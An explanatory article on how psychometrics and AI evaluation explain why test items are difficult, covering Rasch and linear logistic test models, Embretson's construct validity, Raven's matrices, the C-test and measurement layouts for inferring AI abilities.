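# Explaining the difficulty of AI test items from the cognitive demands they make

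## What does it mean to explain why a test item is difficult?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems, called *items*, that researchers use to compare AI systems. A system's score is usually its average over all the items. Two systems that each answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly both score 80%, even if they fail entirely different items. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which items each system failed, why it failed them, or whether it will answer a new item correctly.

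In the 1970s, psychologists began trying to explain why items on human intelligence tests are difficult by working out what a person has to do to solve each type of item. Some AI researchers now take a similar approach, rating each item on the cognitive demands it makes (how much logical reasoning, knowledge or attention it needs) and comparing the ratings with a system's abilities. The fullest attempt is the ADeLe battery of 16,108 rated benchmark items, which José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. Whether such ratings explain failures or only label them depends on what an explanation has to contain.

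### What an average leaves out

*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly models from five families performed across the subject areas within each of 19 benchmarks. Performance was very uneven on some benchmarks, and their averages were more likely to overstate a model's breadth. Removing some items from overrepresented areas changed the averages substantially on uneven benchmarks, while averages on the even ones stayed comparatively stable. A model's score on an uneven benchmark therefore depends partly on how many items from each subject area the benchmark happens to include.

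An average can also combine unrelated failures. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) separates whether a response can be marked at all from whether its answer is right. A model that reaches its token limit before stating an answer gets the same zero as one that reasons to a wrong answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). An item may therefore look hard under a tight limit only because it needs a long response. In 300 pairings of DeepSeek models with questions from the MATH benchmark, no response was cut off this way at a limit of 8,192 tokens.

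Researchers often use average scores because they have nothing better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which tries to put many benchmarks on a common scale, uses them because item-level results are missing for many of the benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty therefore doubles its weight, even though no answers have changed. Averages also predict results on individual items poorly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), the preprint behind ADeLe, makes this one of its main criticisms, since a small change in a task can lead to a very different outcome.

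### Putting a number on difficulty

The *difficulty* of an item is how likely a given population of test-takers, or a given system, is to fail it. This statistical definition is an old one. Scheuneman and Steinhaus (1987) observed in *A Theoretical Framework for the Study of Item Difficulty and Discrimination* that testers had traditionally defined difficulty by examinees' performance and left out the item's own properties. An *ability* is a property that researchers infer in a test-taker and use, together with an item's difficulty, to predict success. A *construct* is the attribute that a test's makers want to measure, such as logical reasoning. Nobody observes a construct directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* as an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume to show in their test performance.

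The simplest model that ties difficulty to ability is the one the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table of who got which items right most probable.

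*Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty* reports fitted difficulties for items in which people had to continue a series of numbers. Some items needed one arithmetic operation (for example, 3, 6, 12, 24, where each number is twice the one before) and some needed two (3, 7, 15, 31, where each number is twice the one before plus one). The difficulties averaged −0.70 for the one-operation items and 1.28 for the two-operation items. For a person whose ability is 0, the gap between ability and difficulty on a typical one-operation item is 0.70, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−0.70)), or about 67%. On a typical two-operation item the gap is −1.28 and the chance is about 22%. For a person whose ability is 1.28, the chances are 88% and 50%.

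The two-parameter model adds a slope to each item, which psychometricians call its *discrimination*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The slope sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. Suppose two items both have difficulty 0, but one has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 0.5. A weak test-taker, with ability −2, has a 2% chance of success on the steep item and a 27% chance on the shallow one. A strong test-taker, with ability 2, has a 98% chance on the steep item and a 73% chance on the shallow one. The steep item is harder for the weak test-taker but easier for the strong one, so which item is more difficult depends on the test-taker's ability.

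Followers of Rasch object to slopes that vary from item to item, which they see as a sign that the items don't all measure one construct. Their remedy is to write and select better items. *Construct Problems with Descriptive IRT* (IRT is item response theory, the family both equations belong to) criticizes a set of slopes for 100 spelling items that the psychometrician Darrell Bock presented in 1996. The psychologist Susan Embretson, in *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, treats the variation as something to explain. A step that is peripheral to the construct, such as making out a cluttered figure in a reasoning test, may lower an item's discrimination.

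A fitted difficulty summarizes responses. The two-operation items have an average difficulty of 1.28 because people often failed them, so using the 1.28 to explain those failures is circular. As Embretson points out, the two-parameter model, like most standard models of its kind, has no term for an item's design features. The program calibrates each item separately, whatever its content, so a new item has no fitted difficulty until somebody has tried it. The informative part of the number-series result is the split between one operation and two, which came from the researchers' knowledge of how they had built the items, not from the Rasch model.

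### Embretson's two questions

In 1983 Embretson, who had been publishing as Susan Whitely, gave this outside knowledge a place in the theory of testing. Her paper, *Construct Validity: Construct Representation versus Nomothetic Span*, divides the question of what a test measures into two parts. *Construct representation* concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge people use to answer the items. *Nomothetic span* concerns how test scores relate to other measures, such as other tests or school grades.

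A test can have plenty of one and little of the other. The review *Construct Validity* repeats two of her examples. Most IQ tests have excellent span, because the scores predict many things, but the specific processes behind the responses are generally unknown. The reverse is true of the cognitive psychologist Michael Posner's verbal encoding task (encoding turns a stimulus into something memory can work with). Psychologists have firmly established the mechanisms behind performance on this task, but people's scores on it correlate poorly with their scores on other measures of verbal encoding.

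In the first case, how people get the answers matters even if IQ scores predict a lot. Yang and Embretson give a reason in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*. Suppose test-takers solve quantitative reasoning items mainly by picking up information from the wrong options. The scores might still correlate with many things, but nobody could interpret them as a measure of general, top-down reasoning. Removing the wrong options might then change the results completely, and nobody could have predicted this from the correlations.

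The two aspects also call for different kinds of study. To find out whether items draw on a process, a researcher changes something in the items that should make the process harder and measures the effect on success rates or response times. The same people can answer all the items, and a second arithmetic operation would lower their success rate even if they all had the same ability. Yang and Embretson also list mathematical modelling and eye-tracking as suitable methods. These methods had until then been more typical of experimental psychology than of test validation.

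Span can't be studied this way. A correlation between two tests depends on how people differ, so a researcher has to give both tests to many people and see whether those who score high on one also score high on the other. If everyone scored the same, there would be no correlation to compute. *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information* also distinguishes differences among people from differences among items. This distinction may partly explain why a task like Posner's can be so well understood and have so little span. Even when researchers know every step of a task, people may not differ much on those steps, or their differences may be unrelated to their scores on other tests.

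The number-series study contains both kinds of evidence. The comparison of one-operation with two-operation items is evidence about representation. For span, the researchers gave the same people five items from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.70, which means that they share about half their variance. That figure deserves some caution because it is an estimate, statistically corrected for the low reliability of a five-item test. The correlation in the data was lower.

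Embretson thought the two aspects were related. If a test's design changes the processes people use, it should also change what the scores correlate with. Matrix items that vary in both the number and the abstractness of their relationships draw on working memory and a capacity for abstraction. Without the abstract relationships, the test measures working memory alone and should correlate with fewer other things.

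Embretson (1996), in *Cognitive Design Principles and the Successful Performer*, applied the idea to two tests of spatial ability. In both, the test-taker compares an unfolded shape with folded, three-dimensional objects. In the older test, a person can reject many of the wrong options by matching surface features, without folding anything mentally, which makes it possible to solve items verbally. She designed the newer test so that feature matching would not work. After removing outliers, she had data from 97 students who took the new test first and 90 who took the old one first, all of whom also took eight reference tests. She concluded that the new design substantially reduced the influence of verbal ability.

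The raw correlations are much less striking. A reference test that involves translating symbols into language correlated at 0.44 with the new test and 0.41 with the old one. The conclusion depends on a factor model, which statistically splits each spatial score into a part associated with spatial skill and a part associated with putting things into words. With groups of this size, the study provides fair support for the claim that design can alter span, but only weak evidence of how much.

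Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, the interlocking laws that connect it with other constructs and with observable behaviour. Embretson objected that evidence about this network could accumulate only after a test existed, so it helped in interpreting the test but did not help anyone write its items. Cronbach and Meehl had covered the study of processes briefly, in a longer list of procedures. Embretson made it a separate half of construct validity and kept most of the network as the other half, which she called nomothetic span.

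Recent work on the validity of AI benchmarks has often emphasized span. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for convergent validity (whether measures of the same thing agree) and discriminant validity (whether measures of different things diverge). *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) explicitly draws on Cronbach and Meehl. One of its recommendations is that two independently built benchmarks for the same task, such as continuing a sequence, should produce strongly correlated scores. Such checks can expose a benchmark with a misleading name, but they can't reveal why a model fails a particular item, because they don't involve analyzing the item itself.

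### What an explanation has to deliver

An explanation of difficulty needs named features of items. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* (Loe, Sun and colleagues, 2018), for example, names five operations that a person may need in order to continue a number series. One is noticing that two series run in parallel, as in 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, 6, 4, 8, where the odd places count up by one and the even places by two. We must also be able to score the features without knowing who failed the item, or the explanation is circular. Embretson at first relied on human raters to score some features of her matrix items. Later, a program could read the features from the specification that generated each item.

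An explanation also needs a rule for deriving difficulty from an item's features. In *Construct Generalization*, the psychometrician A. Jackson Stenner calls this rule a specification equation and gives the example that reading difficulty is proportional to sentence length. In the linear logistic test model, a descendant of the Rasch model, the rule is a weighted sum of features. But a rule can hold for one group of test-takers and fail for another. Scheuneman and Steinhaus treat difficulty as a function of what the item demands and what the examinee brings to it, and they allow that people may solve the same item by different strategies, some easier than others. Such an item has a separate difficulty for each strategy, so a rule that fits people may not fit a machine that uses a different one.

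Finally, an explanation should predict the difficulty of items that nobody has tried. With enough features and enough freedom in choosing the weights, a researcher can fit almost any list of known difficulties. Stenner therefore proposes that researchers write down several competing theories as equations, pick the one that best fits the items they have, and then check whether it predicts the difficulty of untested ones. If it fails, they start again. In *Speculations on the Future of Test Design*, Bejar writes that understanding why items differ in difficulty could let test-makers generate new items with much better control over their difficulty.

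A statistical model could accurately predict which items a system will fail from patterns in the wording that nobody can name, but its users still wouldn't know why the system fails them. The number-series result, though small, has the form of an explanation. It relates difficulty to the number of operations, with the second operation adding about two points. It also implies that new two-operation items should have a difficulty near 1.28 for similar people. If a new batch came out near −0.70, the explanation would be wrong.

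## How do psychologists model difficulty from an item's features?

The number-series items differed mainly in one feature, the number of arithmetic operations. Most test items differ in several features at once, so researchers need to estimate how much each one adds to the difficulty. The psychologist Gerhard Fischer published the standard method, the *linear logistic test model*, in 1973. It keeps the Rasch model's equation for the chance of success but computes each item's difficulty from its features instead of fitting it separately.

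### From features to difficulties

A subject expert first lists the features expected to affect difficulty and records how often each one occurs in each item. The result is a table, which psychometricians call a *Q-matrix*, with a row for each item and a column for each feature. Baghaei and Kubinger (2015), in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R*, warn that filling it in requires judgement and that wrong entries bias everything computed from it. They recommend that experts discuss the entries until they agree.

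A program then takes the Q-matrix and the test-takers' answers and finds the weights, one per feature, that make those answers most probable. The difficulty of an item is the weighted sum of its features:

difficulty = constant + (weight of feature 1 × count of feature 1) + (weight of feature 2 × count of feature 2) + …

In an invented set of pattern puzzles, each puzzle follows one or more rules, and some of the rules involve an abstract relation. The weights in this example are 0.8 per rule and 0.5 per abstract relation, with a constant of −1.5.

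| Puzzle | Rules | Abstract relations | Difficulty | Chance of success at ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.7 | 85% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 71% |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 60% |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1.9 | 29% |

The two columns of counts are the Q-matrix. Puzzle D's difficulty is −1.5 + (3 × 0.8) + (2 × 0.5) = 1.9. A test-taker of ability 1 is 1.7 above the difficulty of puzzle A and 0.9 below that of puzzle D, so the Rasch equation gives them an 85% chance of solving A and a 29% chance of solving D. The same three numbers (−1.5, 0.8 and 0.5) would be enough for a hundred such puzzles, and they also give a difficulty for a puzzle that nobody has tried.

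Fischer's first example was a calculus test with 29 items and eight operations, such as the product rule and the derivative of a sine. The item difficulties he calculated from the operations correlated at 0.87 with the Rasch difficulties. Some operations had negative weights, which implied that needing them made an item easier. Many items used these operations more than once, and Fischer suggested that a student who has mastered a rule can apply it any number of times. When he recorded only whether an item used each operation, instead of how many times, the weights became positive. But Kubinger later found positive weights and a good fit using counts, so it isn't obvious which coding is right in general.

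Two different Q-matrices can also fit equally well, a problem that *Equivalent linear logistic test models* (2000) addresses. If each abstract relation in the puzzles belongs to one of the rules, we could count concrete and abstract rules separately, with weights of 0.8 and 1.3. Puzzle D has one concrete and two abstract rules, so its difficulty is again −1.5 + 0.8 + 2.6 = 1.9. We couldn't tell from any set of answers whether abstractness is an extra burden on an ordinary rule or abstract rules are a separate kind of rule.

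### Why the model usually fails its test

The usual check compares the linear model with the Rasch model on the same answers. The Rasch model always fits at least as well, because it can give each item whatever difficulty suits the data. Statisticians measure its advantage as twice the difference between the models' log-likelihoods (the logarithm of the probability each model gives to the observed answers). If the features fully determine the difficulties, this number should be small, within the range expected from a chi-square distribution.

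Baghaei and Kubinger analyse an English reading test taken by 1,550 applicants to PhD programmes at Tehran University. They used a linear model to predict the difficulty of its 12 items from four cognitive operations. A test statistic above 14.07 would have counted against the model, and theirs was 1,108. The predicted difficulties also correlated at only 0.58 with those estimated separately for each item, so the four operations explained difficulty poorly by both measures.

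Even good theories fail the fit test, which almost always rejects the linear model, according to *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*. Wilson and De Boeck give a clear example in *Descriptive and explanatory item response models* (2004), using data from 316 Belgian students who answered 24 questions about verbal aggression. Each question describes a frustrating situation, such as a bus that fails to stop, and asks whether the student would curse, scold or shout, or would want to. An item's "difficulty" here is how reluctant people are to say yes, but the mathematics is the same as for an ability test. The features were whether the item concerned doing or only wanting, who was to blame, and the type of behaviour. The fit test rejected the model decisively (159.6 on 19 degrees of freedom). Yet the difficulties the model produced correlated at 0.94 with the Rasch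 difficulties, so the features accounted for about 88% of the variance.

The linear model has no error term for difficulty, so it requires two items with the same features to have exactly the same difficulty. This is hardly ever true, and with enough test-takers, a likelihood-ratio test will detect even a small departure. Hohensinn, Kubinger and Reif (2014), in *On robustness and power of the likelihood-ratio test as a model test*, used simulated data to show that the test keeps to its stated rate of false alarms. So when it rejects the model, the features generally do not determine the difficulties exactly, but a researcher usually wants to know how close they come.

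De Boeck (2008), in *Random Item IRT Models*, corrects the model by adding an error term to each item's difficulty, as in ordinary regression. This one extra parameter considerably improved the fit on the same aggression data. The item difficulties had a variance of 1.28 without features in the model, and including the features reduced the unexplained variance to 0.16.

A leftover variance of 0.16 means that a typical item's difficulty differs from its predicted value by about 0.4. If the invented puzzles had errors of that size, most puzzles built like D would have difficulties between 1.1 and 2.7, and our test-taker's chance of success would range from 15% to 48%. Adding the error term also makes the weights less certain. The standard error for doing versus wanting rose from 0.06 to 0.15, because the original model in effect counted thousands of answers as evidence about the features, when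 the evidence came from only 24 items.

Wilson and De Boeck place the linear logistic test model in a larger family of *explanatory item response models*. The Rasch model describes each person and each item with a number but doesn't explain those numbers. To explain them, a researcher can replace the item numbers with item features, the person numbers with facts about the people, or both. In the aggression study, a questionnaire score for how prone a person is to anger explained about 4% of the differences between people, and gender explained even less. The researchers could therefore explain well why some items got fewer yeses than others, but could barely explain why some people gave more. In Embretson's terms, they had much better evidence on construct representation than on nomothetic span.

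### Rules and goals in Raven's matrices

We can't tell from a weight of 0.8 per rule how an extra rule affects the person solving the puzzle. In *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990) tried to find this out for Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, the version of Raven's test for able adults. Each problem is a three-by-three grid with one figure missing and eight options for filling the gap.

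They found that five types of rule covered almost all the problems:

- **Constant in a row:** a feature stays the same along the row.
- **Progression:** a feature changes in steps, such as one square, two squares, three squares.
- **Addition or subtraction:** the figures in two columns combine to make the third.
- **Distribution of three:** three values, such as a diamond, a square and a triangle, each appear once in a row.
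- **Distribution of two:** an element appears in two of the row's cells and is absent from the other.

The last type is the most abstract, because the solver has to match a figure with nothing.

Twelve students solved 34 problems while thinking aloud, and a device tracked their eye movements. Another 22 students solved 40 problems silently, about half from an easier version of the test, and described the rules afterwards. In the first group, the number of rules in a problem explained 57% of the variance in error rates across the 32 problems that fitted the classification.

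| Rules in the problem | Errors, first group | Errors, second group |
|---|---|---|
| One progression | 6% | 9% |
| One addition or subtraction | 17% | 13% |
| One distribution of three | 29% | 25% |
| Two distributions of three | 29% | 21% |
| Two rules of different types | 48% | 54% |
| Three or four distributions of two | 56% | 42% |
| Four rules, mixing distributions of two and three | 59% | 54% |
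| Three distributions of three | 66% | 77% |

An item's difficulty depends on both the type and the number of its rules, but their effects don't simply add up. Adding a second distribution-of-three rule made no difference to the first group's error rate, while adding a third more than doubled it. A model with a single weight per rule can't reproduce that pattern. The evidence for the increase is limited, though, because the first group saw only two problems with three such rules.

 

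Some problems in the harder groups also had misleading cues about which figures belonged together.

The students found the rules one at a time, taking about 10 seconds per rule in problems with two distributions of three and about 24 seconds per rule in problems with three. While looking for the next rule, a solver has to remember the rules already found and keep track of what remains unexplained. Carpenter and colleagues call this *goal management* and argue that extra rules make it harder.

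If the researchers are right, people who do badly on Raven's test should also do badly on other tasks that involve many nested goals. To test this, they gave 45 students the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They taught everyone a strategy beforehand, so the students mainly had to keep track of their goals rather than work out a method. Errors on the two tasks correlated at 0.77, and at 0.57 among the 34 higher scorers. The researchers concede that the puzzle still requires some abstraction, so the correlation doesn't reflect goal management alone.

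They also wrote their theory as two computer programs. FAIRAVEN has no rule for distributions of two and works on all the rules in a problem at once. It solved 23 of the 34 problems, as many as the median student. BETTERAVEN, which solved 32, can handle distributions of two, works on one rule at a time, keeps a record of its goals and can go back when a guess fails.

The researchers then tested impaired versions of BETTERAVEN. Without the distribution-of-two rule, it failed 9 more problems. In other versions, rules beyond a set limit pushed goals out of the program's memory. These versions solved 11 fewer problems than the intact program with a limit of three rules, 8 fewer with a limit of four, and 4 fewer with a limit of five. Most of these failures were on problems with many rules. Unlike a regression, the program contains a mechanism by which an additional rule leads to a wrong answer.

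The programs are only a partial model of the students. People had to type in descriptions of the figures for them, and the programs start with a list of possible rules. FAIRAVEN's error rates were also more extreme than those of the students it imitated. It failed none of the easier problems and 90% of the harder ones, whereas students near the median failed 17% of the easier ones and 70% of the harder ones. The researchers built BETTERAVEN to overcome FAIRAVEN's difficulties on these same problems, so its score of 32 is weak evidence that the theory would work on other problems.

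### When an item needs more than one ability

Fischer's model can include many item features, but it represents each person with only one ability. If abstraction and goal management are separate abilities, a person may be good at one and bad at the other, and the model needs a rule for combining them.

A *compensatory* model adds a person's abilities together before comparing them with the item's difficulty, so strength in one offsets weakness in another. In a *non-compensatory* model, a serious weakness in one required ability keeps the chance of success low, however strong the others are. Embretson's *multicomponent* models are non-compensatory. They split an item into steps, give each step its own difficulty and each person a separate ability for it, and multiply the chances of success on the steps. The item's features can set the difficulty of each step, as they set the difficulty of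 the whole item in Fischer's model.

Two people attempt an item with two steps. The first person's abilities exactly match the difficulty of both steps. The second person is 2 points above the difficulty of the first step and 2 points below that of the second. In a simple compensatory model, the gaps add up to zero for both people, so each has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The multicomponent model multiplies the chances of completing each step, so the first person's chance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and the second person's is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%.

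Analyzing the steps in answering an item can change what a test seems to measure. Baghaei and Kubinger describe a 1987 study in which Embretson and Wetzel divided the task of answering multiple-choice reading questions into two steps, understanding the text and deciding between the options. Features of the decision affected difficulty more than features of the text did. Embretson and Wetzel concluded that the questions measured reasoning as well as verbal ability.

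*Cognitive diagnostic models* go further and treat each skill as something a person either has or lacks. In a common non-compensatory version, someone with every skill an item needs will answer correctly apart from an occasional slip, and someone who lacks even one can only guess. If the slip rate is 10% and the guessing rate is 20%, a person with all the skills has a 90% chance of answering correctly, while anyone else has a 20% chance, whether they lack one skill or all of them.

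Yang and Embretson applied this idea to four matrix items, each chosen to test a different rule. They assumed that people acquire some of the skills in a fixed order, so they expected only eight of the sixteen possible patterns of right and wrong answers. Of 818 young adults, 88.6% produced one of the eight. But the expected patterns include most of the common ones, so about 82% would have matched even if the four answers had been statistically unrelated, given how many people got each item right. A model that allowed for slips and guesses provides better support, because it predicted the number of people with each pattern closely enough to pass a fit test.

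The choice between the two kinds of model matters most for test-takers with uneven abilities. When people's abilities rise and fall together, both kinds rank them in much the same way. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* uses non-compensatory reasoning in an example where an AI system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5, but the prediction is failure because the second ability is 2 and the item demands 4.

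### Why a good fit can prove little

Once researchers have seen which items people failed, they can usually find some feature that the hard ones share. Kubinger tried to explain the difficulty of a university statistics exam by the operations it required, such as checking whether data are paired. The model did not fit until he added features such as an item's position in the booklet and the length of its text. Those features may be real causes of difficulty, but he used the same answers to choose them and to confirm them.

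Smaller choices also matter. The 57% figure for Raven's matrices leaves out constant rules, and counting them lowers it to 45%. Carpenter and colleagues left them out because problems with a constant rule were about as easy as comparable problems without one, but they learned this from the same students' errors.

Even meaningless features will explain some of the variance in item difficulty. If we fill the columns of a Q-matrix with random numbers and run an ordinary regression, they will explain, on average, a share equal to the number of features divided by one less than the number of items. This gives a rough baseline for the studies above.

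| Test | Items | Features | Variance explained | Expected from random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 29 | 8 | 76% | 29% |
| English reading | 12 | 4 | 34% | 36% |
| Verbal aggression | 24 | 4 | 88% | 17% |
| Raven's matrices | 32 | 1 | 57% | 3% |

The four reading operations did no better than random numbers would have. The other three results are far above this chance level. But the chance level applies only if the researchers chose their features once, without looking at the answers. If they tried many features and kept the best, chance alone could explain a larger share.

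The remedy is Stenner's check on untested items, which a researcher can run by setting some items aside before choosing the features and estimating the weights. Baghaei and Kubinger insist on an independent sample for any model that someone has adjusted after seeing the data. But giving the old items to new people would not be enough to test the features. If long items happened to be the hard ones in the first sample, they would probably be hard in the second too, whether or not length was the cause. Near-copies of the old items have the same weakness.

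The rules from the Raven study have passed part of this test. Embretson combined them into a measure of *memory load*, roughly the number of relationships a person has to try before reaching the ones that solve the item, and applied it to 150 matrix items she had designed. Yang and Embretson report that memory load and the number of distinct elements explained 57.5% of the variance in difficulty, and that adding details of how the figures were drawn raised this to 61%. The features therefore carried over to new items, but this didn't test whether the weights would, because the regression estimated them afresh from the new items' difficulties.

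## How did AI evaluation move from scoring tasks to inferring abilities?

Embretson's features carried over to new matrix items, but she still needed people's answers to find out how much each feature added to the difficulty. In 1998 the computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado proposed a test whose item difficulties a computer could calculate before anyone took it. It did not succeed as an intelligence test for machines, but over the next 25 years Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues tried several other ways to measure difficulty without a population of test-takers.

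### Computing difficulty without test-takers

In their test, the C-test, the test-taker continues a series of letters. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, prints several examples with their complexity, including these two:

| Series | Answer | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| a, d, g, j, … | m | 9 |
| a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g | 12 |

In the first series, each letter comes three places after the previous one. The second alternates between two series, one going backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one going forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e, g).

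The complexity figures come from algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex an object is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A thousand repetitions of the letter a are simple by this measure, because a very short program can print them. A thousand random letters are complex, because a program can do little better than list them all. This quantity is called Kolmogorov complexity, and no general method can compute it. The C-test uses a variant of a computable substitute by Leonid Levin, which also takes running time into account:

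complexity = the lowest value of (program length + logarithm of running time) among all programs that produce the series

A computer generates the series and discards those with more than one defensible continuation.

The value also depends on the programming language, though changing the language can alter it only by a limited amount, however long the object is. That amount hardly matters for long objects, but for a short series the change could easily exceed the difference between 9 and 12. Hernández-Orallo says the conditions on the generated series reduce this dependence.

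In preliminary experiments, people's success on a series was related to its complexity, which concerns construct representation. Their C-test results were also related to their IQ scores, which concerns nomothetic span. Hernández-Orallo's survey gives no figure for either correlation, so it's hard to judge how well complexity explains difficulty. People may also find the answer without looking for the shortest program.

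### A small program with an average IQ

Sanghi and Dowe (2003) challenged IQ tests more directly in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. Their program has about 960 lines of code and uses keywords to identify the type of question. If it finds "what" and "sequence", for example, it checks the numbers against a few common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by a constant, and applies the one that fits. To complete a word, it tries every entry in a word list. It has no method for matrices, directions, comparisons or pictures.

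The program averaged 96.27 on 12 IQ tests, where the human average is about 100. Sanghi and Dowe helped it by reformatting most of the questions before entering them, and where they couldn't enter a multiple-choice question, they credited the program with the score expected from guessing. The average also depends heavily on the choice of tests. Eight of the 12 were by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged 105.5 on those. On the other four it scored 108, 84, 60 and 59.

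Even so, a score of 108 doesn't mean that the program had slightly above-average intelligence. People who are good at number series tend to be good at many other things, so we can learn something about a person's wider abilities from a few series. The program could continue series and do very little else. The correlations that support IQ tests describe how people differ, and they need not hold for a machine. Hernández-Orallo also points out that psychologists have studied the relation between items and abilities only in humans, so the same items may measure something different in a machine.

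This was a problem for the C-test too, since it consists of the kind of item the program was good at. Complexity may be a good measure of how hard it is to discover a rule from scratch, but the program didn't have to discover the rules because Sanghi and Dowe had put the common ones in.

The obvious remedy is to use questions the programmers have not seen. In 2011, Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, made this a condition of his challenge to Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* In their reply, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) recall that the 2003 program exploited the small number of formats in most IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo later added that testers would have to keep replacing their questions as machines learned to answer them.

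Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues also extended the C-test's approach from letter series to simple interactive environments, where a test-taker learns from rewards. They gave one such test to people and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns by trial and error. The results were consistent within each group but did not reflect the real difference between people and the algorithm, so computing the difficulty of each task had not been enough to put people and machines on a meaningful common scale. Hernández-Orallo lists many limitations of the experiment that may explain this, including the simplicity of the patterns and the absence of any social behaviour.

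### Performance and ability

AI researchers had usually avoided the question of what their tests measured by evaluating systems on particular tasks. This makes sense for a chess program, whose users only want to know how well it plays chess. In the 2014 survey and its journal version, *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016), Hernández-Orallo argues that this approach makes less sense for systems that are supposed to handle tasks nobody has prepared them for. A system might do well on 50 tasks by containing 50 separate programs and choosing between them, and we couldn't predict from its scores how it would do on another task.

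He therefore distinguishes *task-oriented* from *ability-oriented* evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation measures performance, which depends on both the system and the set of items:

performance = sum over all items of (weight of the item × expected score on the item)

The weights are usually equal, but the mix of items still matters, as it did on the uneven benchmarks. The reference entry *Evaluation*, by Hernández-Orallo and three colleagues, illustrates this with negation. Suppose a system correctly answers 90% of questions with a single negation but only 20% of those with a double negation. It will score 76% on a test where four-fifths of the questions have a single negation and the rest have a double negation, but 34% if those proportions are reversed. Its ability to handle negation should be the same in both cases, because the system hasn't changed.

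On this view, an ability is a property of the system that lets it perform well across a range of tasks. An ability may be necessary for a task but not sufficient. Driving a car, for example, requires spatial ability but also other things.

To turn this into a measurement, we need a scale of difficulty and a point on it. *From Tasks to Tests*, a chapter of Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), addresses this problem and opens with a distinction the psychologist Edward Thorndike made in 1927. Thorndike defined *area* as the total number of tasks a person does correctly, and *altitude* as the difficulty at which they reach a given rate of success. A benchmark score is an area, so adding easy items raises it without changing the altitude.

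### Why not compare systems with each other?

Item response theory puts ability and difficulty on one scale, but it estimates both from the answers of many test-takers. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) objects that the estimates are relative to that population. If researchers add new systems to the data, an old system's estimated ability may change even though the system has not. This is a serious drawback when new and better systems keep appearing.

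If the Rasch model fits, adding new systems only moves the zero point of the scale, and keeping some items in common between the old and new data can correct for this. But the correction works only if roughly the same items are hard for the old and new systems. Long multiplication might be harder than trivia questions for older systems but easier for newer ones that have a calculator. The items would then have no single order of difficulty across both groups.

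Methods based on correlations, such as factor analysis, also need test-takers who differ, so they don't work on a single system. Researchers who study animal cognition often have very few subjects, so they vary the tasks carefully instead. Burden and colleagues wanted to do the same for AI systems, with many more items and more complicated inferences.

### How a measurement layout works

One method for inferring abilities is the *measurement layout*, a diagram of how an item's features and a system's abilities lead to success or failure, with an equation for each link. Its first application used the results of 68 entrants on 69 fairly simple tasks from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs control an agent that searches for a reward in a three-dimensional arena.

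The researchers first record the demands of each item. In this case, the demands were the reward's size and distance, whether it was to the left or right, and whether it was behind the agent.

Next they decided which abilities meet those demands. They gave each agent a navigation ability and a visual ability, as well as a possible bias towards one side and a level of noise. Each ability is measured in the same unit as the demand it meets. If distance were measured in metres, an agent with a navigation ability of 20 would do very well when the reward was much closer than 20 metres, manage the navigation half the time at 20 metres, and usually fail when the reward was much farther away. Ability in this sense is close to Thorndike's altitude.

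The researchers then write the equations. Leaving out the side bias, the one for navigation is:

P(navigation succeeds) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(navigation ability − distance × (1 + ½ × behind))))

The variable "behind" is 0 for a reward in front of the agent, 0.5 for one at the side and 1 for one behind it. If an agent has a navigation ability of 2.5 and the reward is 1.5 units in front of it, its ability exceeds the demand by 1 and it has a 73% chance of navigating to the reward. If the reward is the same distance behind it, the demand rises to 2.25 and the chance falls to 56%.

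The vision equation compares the agent's visual ability with how small the reward is. Because the agent must both see the reward and reach it, the layout multiplies the probabilities of doing each, as in Embretson's multicomponent models, and then adjusts the result for noise.

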